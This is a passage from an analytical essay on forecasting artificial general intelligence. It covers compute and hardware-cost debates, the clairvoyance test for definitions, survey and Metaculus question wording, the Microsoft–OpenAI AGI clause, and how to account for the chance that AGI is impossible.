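Dan Fu, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, and a vice president at Together AI, replied the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument. He accepts that the constraints are real but says leading training runs use only about 20% of their chips' computing capacity, and models answering users often use less than 10%. Better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the rest. He adds that the models of late 2025 had been trained on older hardware, so nobody had yet seen a model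 trained on a cluster of more than 100,000 of the newest chips.

Other figures for training vary widely. Baobao Algorithm Notes, a Chinese technical blog, puts DeepSeek-V3, one of Fu's examples, at 36 to 37%. Part of the difference may come from how each source defines a chip's top speed, which doubles when the numbers it processes are half as long. Lambda (2025), a company that rents out AI chips, cites up to 47% for well-tuned software. At the low end, Machine Heart's *Musk’s 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* relays a report that xAI's roughly 550,000 chips were doing the useful work of about 60,000.

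Fu's low figure for answering users partly reflects Dettmers's point. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that generating text is usually limited by memory, so low use of the arithmetic units is normal and doesn't mean programmers could easily use them more. But SemiAnalysis also records software improvements that made the same chips more than ten times as productive within weeks of a model's release.

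Even on Fu's figures, raising the use of training capacity from 20% to 100% would only multiply useful computation by five. Epoch AI finds that leading developers have increased training computation fivefold every year since 2020, so perfect software would provide about one year of growth at that rate. Moving from 8-bit to 4-bit training would add a further 1.9-fold gain, according to NVIDIA's *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*.

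The two men disagree less about AI than their titles suggest. In a January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, both recommended handing much more work to AI agents. Dettmers wrote that month that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. He still denies that AGI will arrive, but he could accept that machines will do a large share of office work.

### How the predictions did in 2026

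Chips have kept improving per dollar since 2018, contrary to the claim that they stopped that year. Carlsmith listed the V100, a leading chip of that time, at up to 10¹⁴ operations a second for about $10,000. An H100 does about ten times as many at the same 16-bit precision, and Epoch AI prices it at $26,000 in 2025, so it delivers almost four times as many operations per dollar. Epoch AI rates the performance per dollar of Nvidia's newer GB300 at 2.3 times the H100's, which is about nine times the V100's. Across all the AI chips that companies bought, performance per dollar rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025.

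Shorter numbers don't explain most of this. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits in the numbers it handles, so doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long doesn't count as a gain. Dettmers could object that these are top speeds, which mean little if data arrives too slowly. But NVIDIA reports that in tests on a real model, its GB200 delivered almost twice as much training per dollar as the H100, slightly more than the specifications suggest. NVIDIA has an interest in that result, though the tests are an industry standard.

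Dettmers was closer to the truth about the pattern of improvement. Performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled over a year as a new generation of chips took over, so a pause between generations can be mistaken for the end of progress.

Data centres kept growing too. Epoch AI finds that the record for data-centre computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Meta expects a site with more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. Models also kept improving. Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. The index shows no plateau as of November 2026, although Dettmers suggested in late 2025 that Google's Gemini might mark one.

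These figures are nevertheless what Dettmers's rule about exponential resources predicts, since the index rises in a straight line while training computation grows fivefold each year. Better chips cover only a small part of that growth, and Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training rises 3.5-fold a year. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost more than $500 billion in five years. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together invested $413 billion in capital in 2025, 84% more than the year before. If that growth continued, they would spend about $8.7 trillion in 2030, more than a quarter of today's American economy. Spending growth will therefore have to slow, even if Dettmers's date is a few years early.

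Slower spending need not stop progress, because the same ability keeps getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), co-written by Neil Thompson of MIT, finds that the price of reaching a given score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming falls five- to tenfold each year. Better hardware alone would lower it only about 1.5-fold a year, so most of the fall must come from better methods and from competition between companies. This supports Fu's view that software can still improve a lot, but the finding covers only abilities that models already have. Reaching a new ability for the first time may still be very expensive.

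### Whether any of these limits resembles the speed of light

Landauer's principle is the closest equivalent in computing to the light-speed limit, because it follows from a well-tested law and gives an exact minimum for the heat released by erasing one bit, kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues confirmed it by erasing a bit stored in the position of a microscopic bead. The heat approached the minimum as they erased the bit more slowly. But nobody has shown from the principle that AGI needs more erasures than a power station could supply the energy for. Brains obey the same principle, and today's data centres have tens of millions of times as much power as a brain.

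Dettmers's rule about resources describes a different kind of difficulty from the light-speed limit. If each equal gain in ability takes ten times the resources of the last, any level of ability is possible in principle, but at some point people will stop paying for further gains. To show that AGI lies beyond that point, Dettmers would have to estimate how far away it is on some scale of ability and what resources each step requires. He doesn't do this, and improvements in method keep changing the resources required.

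The speed of light limits computers. Light travels only 15 centimetres in one clock cycle of a two-gigahertz chip, so a processor must wait for data from the other side of a building even with perfect wiring. This delay is one reason moving data slows computers down. But nerve signals travel at about 120 metres a second at most, more than two million times slower than light, and brains still do general intellectual work. The delay affects how engineers arrange a machine and how fast it can think, but nobody has shown that it prevents a machine from thinking as well as a person.

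## What a definition must fix before AGI can be forecast

A definition of AGI can have clear examples and still be too loose to forecast, because a forecaster needs a rule for deciding whether AGI has been achieved. Decision analysts check such rules with the clairvoyance test. Ronald Howard, a founder of the field, imagined a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument but has no judgement. An event is well defined if the clairvoyant could say whether it happened without asking what anyone meant.

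"It will rain in Oxford tomorrow" fails the clairvoyant test because a clairvoyant who knows where every drop will land would still have to ask whether drizzle counts and whether rain in one suburb is enough. "The rain gauge at the Radcliffe Observatory will collect at least 0.2 millimetres tomorrow" passes because it specifies the place and the amount.

An event can pass the test even if it almost certainly won't happen. For example, "By 2100 a spacecraft will beat a light beam from Earth to Alpha Centauri" passes easily. By this test, faster-than-light travel is a better subject for a forecast than AGI, although AGI is far more likely.

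### Three definitions that fail the test

The clairvoyant would still have to ask whether "most" in the OpenAI charter's phrase "most economically valuable work" refers to jobs, hours or wages, which humans to compare the system with, and whether it must actually be doing the work. Well-informed people already disagree about the definition. Ajeya Cotra wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that the commentator Dean Ball thought the model Claude Opus 4.5 at least met OpenAI's definition, and that she and many others disagreed. Todd takes the charter to mean that an employer would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job, which is stricter than "most".

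Toner quotes a Google DeepMind definition, "AI that's at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks". Because this definition leaves out economic value, it gives no way to decide how to count tasks. Writing a novel could be one task or several thousand, and a system might do most tasks under one way of counting and few under another.

She also quotes a definition from Chollet, "a system that can efficiently acquire new skills outside of its training data". The clairvoyant could read all of the training data and watch every lesson, but would still need to know how quickly a system must learn to count as efficient, and how different a skill must be from those in the training data to count as new. For example, a model that has read about whist and then learns bridge has learned a new game, but one similar to a game it had already read about.

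### What has to be fixed

Besides the comparison group and the tasks, Aguilera Briones counts the conditions of access and effort among the choices that a definition can hide. Forecasters need a longer list:

1. The range of tasks, with a date, because the list of valuable tasks keeps changing.
2. The human comparison group. The median adult, the median person paid to do the task and the best person alive are very different standards.
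3. Cost and speed. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports Chollet's estimate that a single puzzle cost one model about $30 in an efficient mode and $3,000 in a less efficient one. If a person would do the puzzle for $20 and the limit is five times the human price, the model passes in the first mode and fails in the second.
4. Autonomy. A system that needs a person to check every step may do excellent work without replacing anyone.
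5. Reliability. A system that succeeds half the time is useful for suggesting proofs and useless for paying salaries.
6. Whether physical work counts. If it does, AGI has to wait for robots.
7. Existence or deployment. A system might exist in a laboratory for years before anyone can buy it, and be on sale for decades before most firms use it.
8. Who judges, and by when. Even precise criteria need someone to run the test and publish the result.

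### From the charter to resolution criteria

The first choice in making the charter usable is what "most" should measure. Suppose an economy has 100 workers in three jobs:

| Job | Workers | Pay each | Share of workers | Share of all wages | Share of non-physical wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk | 60 | $30,000 | 60% | 32% | 44% |
| Nurse | 25 | $60,000 | 25% | 27% | Excluded |
| Engineer | 15 | $150,000 | 15% | 41% | 56% |

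A machine that outperforms only the clerks is better than humans at most of the work if we measure work by the number of workers, but not if we measure it by wages. A machine that outperforms only the engineers is better at most of the work only if we measure by wages and leave out nursing as physical. The last column is a reasonable choice because "economically valuable" suggests wages and most people who discuss AGI mean intellectual work, but the other columns would be reasonable too.

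The US government's O*NET database describes the tasks in about 900 occupations, which gives a list that nobody designed to flatter or embarrass a machine. The charter definition could then become the following set of criteria, all of which a system must meet by the end of 2040:

1. Any American company can buy access to the system.
2. A named institute draws 500 non-physical tasks at random from the January 2025 database. A task's chance of selection is proportional to the wages that employers paid for it in 2024.
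3. Eleven people who do the job for a living each do the task once. The system does it ten times from the same written instructions, with no further help.
4. Graders who don't know which results are human rank them all. The system passes a task if at least eight of its ten attempts beat the median human result.
5. Each attempt costs no more than the median worker's pay for the task, and takes no longer.
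6. The system passes at least 270 of the 500 tasks, and the institute publishes the result.

The pass mark is a little above half to allow for luck. A system that could do exactly half of the work would reach 270 in about 4% of such tests. If the average task took four hours at $50 an hour, the 5,500 pieces of human work would cost $1.1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of training a leading model.

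The clairvoyant could now answer, apart from small questions about how the institute sets up each task. But the criteria only approximate the original idea. A system might pass and still make a poor employee, because a job is more than a set of separate tasks, and some tasks, such as winning back an unhappy client, take months and can't be repeated ten times. If the institute ran out of money, the answer would be no even if the machine existed. A forecaster has to accept some of these mismatches, because without written criteria two people who both say "30% by 2040" may be predicting different events.

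### How wording moves the dates

The wording of a question can change AI researchers' forecasts by decades. AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). It asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. It asked 774 others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable, meaning that unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast gave this a 50% chance only by 2116.

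The two dates should be almost the same. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. Slow adoption doesn't explain the gap either, since both questions were about what machines could do, not what employers would choose. AI Impacts had told respondents to ignore jobs where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

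One possible explanation is that people answering about occupations first had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. Imagining a robot surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that "every task" doesn't. An earlier survey of 352 researchers, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), found a similar gap, with full automation 122 years away and machines that outperform people at every task only 45 years away. The date for full automation also moved from 2164 to 2116 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. These forecasts are weak evidence about timing because they can change by half a century in a year, and by even more when the question is worded differently.

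*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey conducted in 2019, defined human-level machine intelligence in more detail, as machines that can do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them in 2019. This specifies the share of tasks, the comparison group and the year, but not the cost. The machines also only have to do this "collectively", so a collection of Pinker's gadgets could qualify without any one of them being general.

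Comparisons between individual forecasters have the same problem. FutureSearch tracks how prominent AI forecasters change their minds. It applies one definition to all of them, that most purely cognitive work can be automated at better quality, speed and cost than people offer, and admits that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them.

### What the 2050 and 2047 medians measure

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. The panel answered in April and May, before the release of GPT-6 Astra and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

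The definition specifies most of the items on the list. An AGI must be commercially available. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This standard is much harder to meet than the charter's. A system that took over all office work except one obscure speciality would not qualify, so someone could expect AGI in OpenAI's sense by 2035 without disagreeing with the panel. The wording varies even within the article, where a footnote describes the standard as "top human performance" on "the vast majority" of non-physical work tasks.

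The forecast event is that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance. The year 2050 is the median date *if* it happens, so the chance of it happening by then is roughly 50% of 80%, or 40%. The experts' other figures convert in the same way:

| Year | Chance by then, if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
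|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057, seven years later than the headline figure. These are approximations, because multiplying a group's medians doesn't give exactly the median of its members' products. The year 2047 appears in both this survey and the one by AI Impacts by coincidence. The superforecasters' date is conditional on AGI arriving this century and covers office work, while the researchers' date is unconditional and covers every task, including physical ones.

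If a panel decides whether AGI has arrived, the clairvoyant can answer by counting the panel's judgements. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a similar approach for questions that nobody can score objectively: testing how well forecasters predict one another's judgements. The drawback is that forecasters must partly predict how the panel members will behave, since they might recognise AGI years late or split over a borderline system. Such questions are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the first results from its LEAP panel in *Introducing LEAP*, and later had to revise its report because of an error involving a question framed this way.

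### The Metaculus questions

Newspapers often take their dates for AGI from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts. It has two main questions on the subject. The easier one is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Metaculus originally asked about "artificial general intelligence" here, and the page's address still contains those words. A single system must do four things:

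- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots
- score at least 90% on the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can work out what a pronoun refers to
- do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from pictures of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
- explore all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game from 1984, after less than 100 hours of play.

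These conditions are precise, but several are outdated. Nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019, and Metaculus resolved a separate question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), as "Ambiguous". The limit on SAT papers made sense when developers chose training data by hand, but the training data of a model trained on much of the internet probably includes more than ten. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) relays a post by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, who thought in February 2026 that GPT models had met every condition except the video game. But he credited three different models, and the question requires one system to meet all the conditions. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* describes trying the game with an OpenAI agent and concludes that the agent satisfied the original intention of the criterion, though it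 struggled with the exact challenge.

Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) set a harder standard. According to Manifold's copy of the criteria, a system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt, average 90% on a large set of exam questions, and assemble a detailed scale model of a 1970s Ferrari from written instructions. To exclude a bundle of specialised programs, the criteria also require the system to be "unified", able for example to describe its progress while it builds the model.

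The older version of the Metaculus question also required at least 75% on every subject in the exam set, but the March 2026 text in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only a minimum average across those subjects. A system that would have failed the older version because of one very weak subject could therefore pass now.

The harder question can resolve in three ways: a direct demonstration, a credible statement by the developers that their system meets the criteria, or a majority vote of the question's author and two experts he chooses. The vote fails the clairvoyance test because it depends on judgement, but it is a sensible precaution. Without it, the question could stay open for years after a capable system appeared if no company wanted to run the model car test.

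Both questions were open in mid-2026. Metaculus gave a median of September 2027 for weakly general AI, with the middle half of the forecast running from September 2026 to November 2029. For general AI the median was November 2030, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. The median for weakly general AI had been 2050 in early 2020, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that it fell from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. January 2026 then passed and the median moved later, even though AI had improved enormously. Forecasters apparently predicted AI's progress better than they predicted whether anyone would meet the question's specific conditions.

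The harder question has the opposite weakness, because a system could meet all its conditions and still be unable to hold an office job. Manifold's prediction market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* will resolve based on whether its creator feels comfortable calling a system that meets those conditions AGI. Its few traders give a 76% chance that the question is too weak.

### A contract that had to define AGI

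Microsoft and OpenAI had billions of dollars at stake in the definition of AGI, far more than a forecaster risks by wording a question badly. Under a clause in their partnership, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause from 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft.

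The charter's definition was too vague for this. A 2023 agreement, which The Information reported on in December 2024, used the $100 billion profit test instead. The sum was roughly the maximum that OpenAI owed its earliest investors. The test is less exact than its figure because it concerns an *ability* to make profits. The clairvoyant could read every future set of accounts and still not know whether a system could have earned $100 billion under better managers. A narrow program for designing drugs might also pass the test, while a highly capable general system might fail because it had cheap competitors.

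The companies next changed who decided whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. TechRadar's *Microsoft says once AGI is declared by OpenAI it will be verified* describes the original clause as vague and for OpenAI alone to invoke, although OpenAI stood to gain from invoking it. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. In February 2026 the companies announced that the contractual definition of AGI had not changed.

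Two months later the companies replaced most of this with dates. Under the April 2026 agreement, Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and OpenAI pays it a share of revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concludes from this phrase that the AGI clause no longer applies. Brockman's remark in September that AGI no longer triggered anything in the contract supports him. OpenAI (2026) said the new terms were needed for flexibility and predictability.

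OpenAI and Microsoft had expert lawyers and strong reasons to define AGI. They tried a slogan, a profit figure and a panel, then stopped relying on the term. They may have had other reasons for dropping it, such as OpenAI's wish to sell through other cloud providers. But a calendar date passes the clairvoyance test, unlike any of their definitions of AGI.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think better criteria would not help much. Their AI Snake Oil essay *AGI is not a milestone* contrasts AGI with the Manhattan Project's atomic bomb, whose explosion was unmistakable and changed the world at once. They argue that AGI's arrival will be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, because no level of ability has special significance and the economic effects of a new technology depend on how people adopt it, which took decades for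 electricity and computers. In their view, a company's announcement that it has built AGI therefore gives businesses and governments no reason to act differently.

Kapoor and Narayanan divide definitions of AGI into three kinds and find a flaw in each. Definitions based on a system's internal workings are hard to test because nobody can easily observe understanding. Definitions based on benchmarks encourage developers to beat the benchmark without making anything useful. The charter's definition is based on impact, which they consider the right thing to care about, but they say it describes the state of the world rather than a system. For example, whether AI can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on patients. They think society shouldn't, in which case no AI will fully do that job, however capable it is.

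The medical example is a good reason to separate ability from permission, but a definition can do that by testing only work that a system may legally do. The point about thresholds is true but less damaging than it sounds. Nothing special happens when a river rises past the official flood-warning level, yet people who live beside it want to know when it will. Slow adoption doesn't make the start of a technology unimportant either. Thomas Edison opened his power station in Manhattan in 1882, and electricity didn't drive half of the machinery in American factories until around 1920. Anyone who foresaw the power station could have started planning for electric factories.

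Kapoor and Narayanan are more convincing about announcements. They predicted in 2025 that companies would have strong incentives to declare some system AGI, and the claims about Astra a year later came with no test that anyone could act on. It is also unclear how much AGI would change the economy. Metaculus has a forecast, from only 35 people, of world economic growth five years after AGI. The middle half of that forecast runs from 3.4%, which is close to normal, to 11.6%, which is unprecedented.

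But Kapoor and Narayanan go too far in saying that AGI has no implications for policy under any definition. If anyone could buy a system that met the Forecasting Research Institute's standard, for at most five times the cost of a person, governments would have good reason to review how they train accountants and tax wages. Kapoor and Narayanan also want early warning of AI that can speed up its own development, because it might bring sudden changes. They object that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, but that is a reason to forecast it separately.

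### Forecasting something more concrete

Forecasters can instead predict particular abilities or effects. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. The panel also forecast the length of the longest task an AI would complete at that success rate by the end of 2026, with medians between 3 and 4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so evidence on this forecast came much sooner than it has for any forecast of AGI.

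But an ability that is easy to measure may be a poor guide to the event people care about. *Towards Better Milestones for Monitoring AI Capabilities* gives the example of bar exams, which contain all the information a candidate needs and so don't test the memory and reliability that practising law requires. It recommends defining milestones by real tasks with real economic effects. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to do this in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Its "Automated Coder" is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This definition is directly relevant to how fast AI might improve, but companies will probably never face that choice, so the clairvoyant would have to know what executives would decide if they did.

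Forecasters have long faced this trade-off. In a class published by Edge (2015), the psychologist Philip Tetlock said that tournament questions have to be small so that someone can settle them rigorously. He proposed using clusters of small questions to address a large one. For AGI, a cluster might include the length of tasks AI can do reliably, the share of customer complaints that firms handle without staff, the wages of junior programmers, and whether a robot can clean an unfamiliar house. If most of these changed as an early-AGI forecast implied, they would support the forecast even without an agreed definition. However, a cluster can't supply a single date, and someone still has to argue that its questions bear on the larger one.

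### Allowing for the chance that AGI is impossible

Every forecast of a date also includes a judgement about whether the event can happen at all. For any definition that passes the clairvoyance test,

P(AGI by year t) = P(AGI is possible) × P(AGI by year t, if it is possible)

where "possible" means that the laws of nature and mathematics allow it. Difficulty and cost belong in the second factor. Suppose two people agree that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it is possible. One is 95% sure that it is possible, and the other is so impressed by the mathematical arguments against it that she puts the figure at 10%. Their forecasts for 2050 should be 47.5% and 5%. The second person shouldn't give a median date, because her overall probability never reaches 50%. If a survey asks only for the year in which she expects AGI, assuming it arrives, her doubt disappears from the result.

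This is why the 80% figure in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey matters as much as the 2050 date. The other 20% covers impossibility, arrival after 2100, a disaster that stops research, and a panel that never agrees. The overall figures in the table above already account for impossibility, so reducing them for it again would count it twice.

On Metaculus, doubters can put probability beyond the end of a question's range. In 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed the community putting 1.7% after 2199 for general AI. For the weaker version, the community put 2.2% after 2200. These figures probably understate the doubt among informed people, because convinced sceptics may not bother to forecast on such a site and nobody alive today will live to be scored on a forecast about 2200.

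Sceptics can also state their doubts as numbers. In a discussion of the online post *I don't think the probability of AGI this year is above 10%*, one commenter put the chance of AGI before the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000. An estimate like this is more useful than calling AGI a fantasy, because other people can compare it with their own and eventually score its accuracy.

No evidence can change a probability of exactly zero. Suppose someone thinks AGI has a 10% chance of being possible, and then a machine passes a test that she considers 90% likely if AGI is possible and 30% likely if it isn't. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, her new figure is 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.27), or 25%. If she had started at zero, her figure would have stayed at zero after any number of such tests. Zero is appropriate only for contradictions, so a physicist should give even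 faster-than-light travel a tiny probability, because relativity could be wrong.

If the clairvoyant couldn't say whether the event had happened, the question needs to be rewritten, because a probability would have no definite event to describe. Doubt about whether a definition means anything therefore can't be entered in the formula as a low probability. Someone undecided between two clear definitions should give a forecast for each, since an average of the two wouldn't apply to either definition.

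AGI's failure to arrive by a given date is also evidence about whether it will arrive later. By the experts' figures, AGI has a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, a 40% chance of arriving between then and 2100, and a 20% chance of doing neither. If 2050 passes without AGI, only the last two possibilities remain, and the chance of AGI before 2100 should fall from 80% to 40 ÷ (40 + 20), or about 67%.
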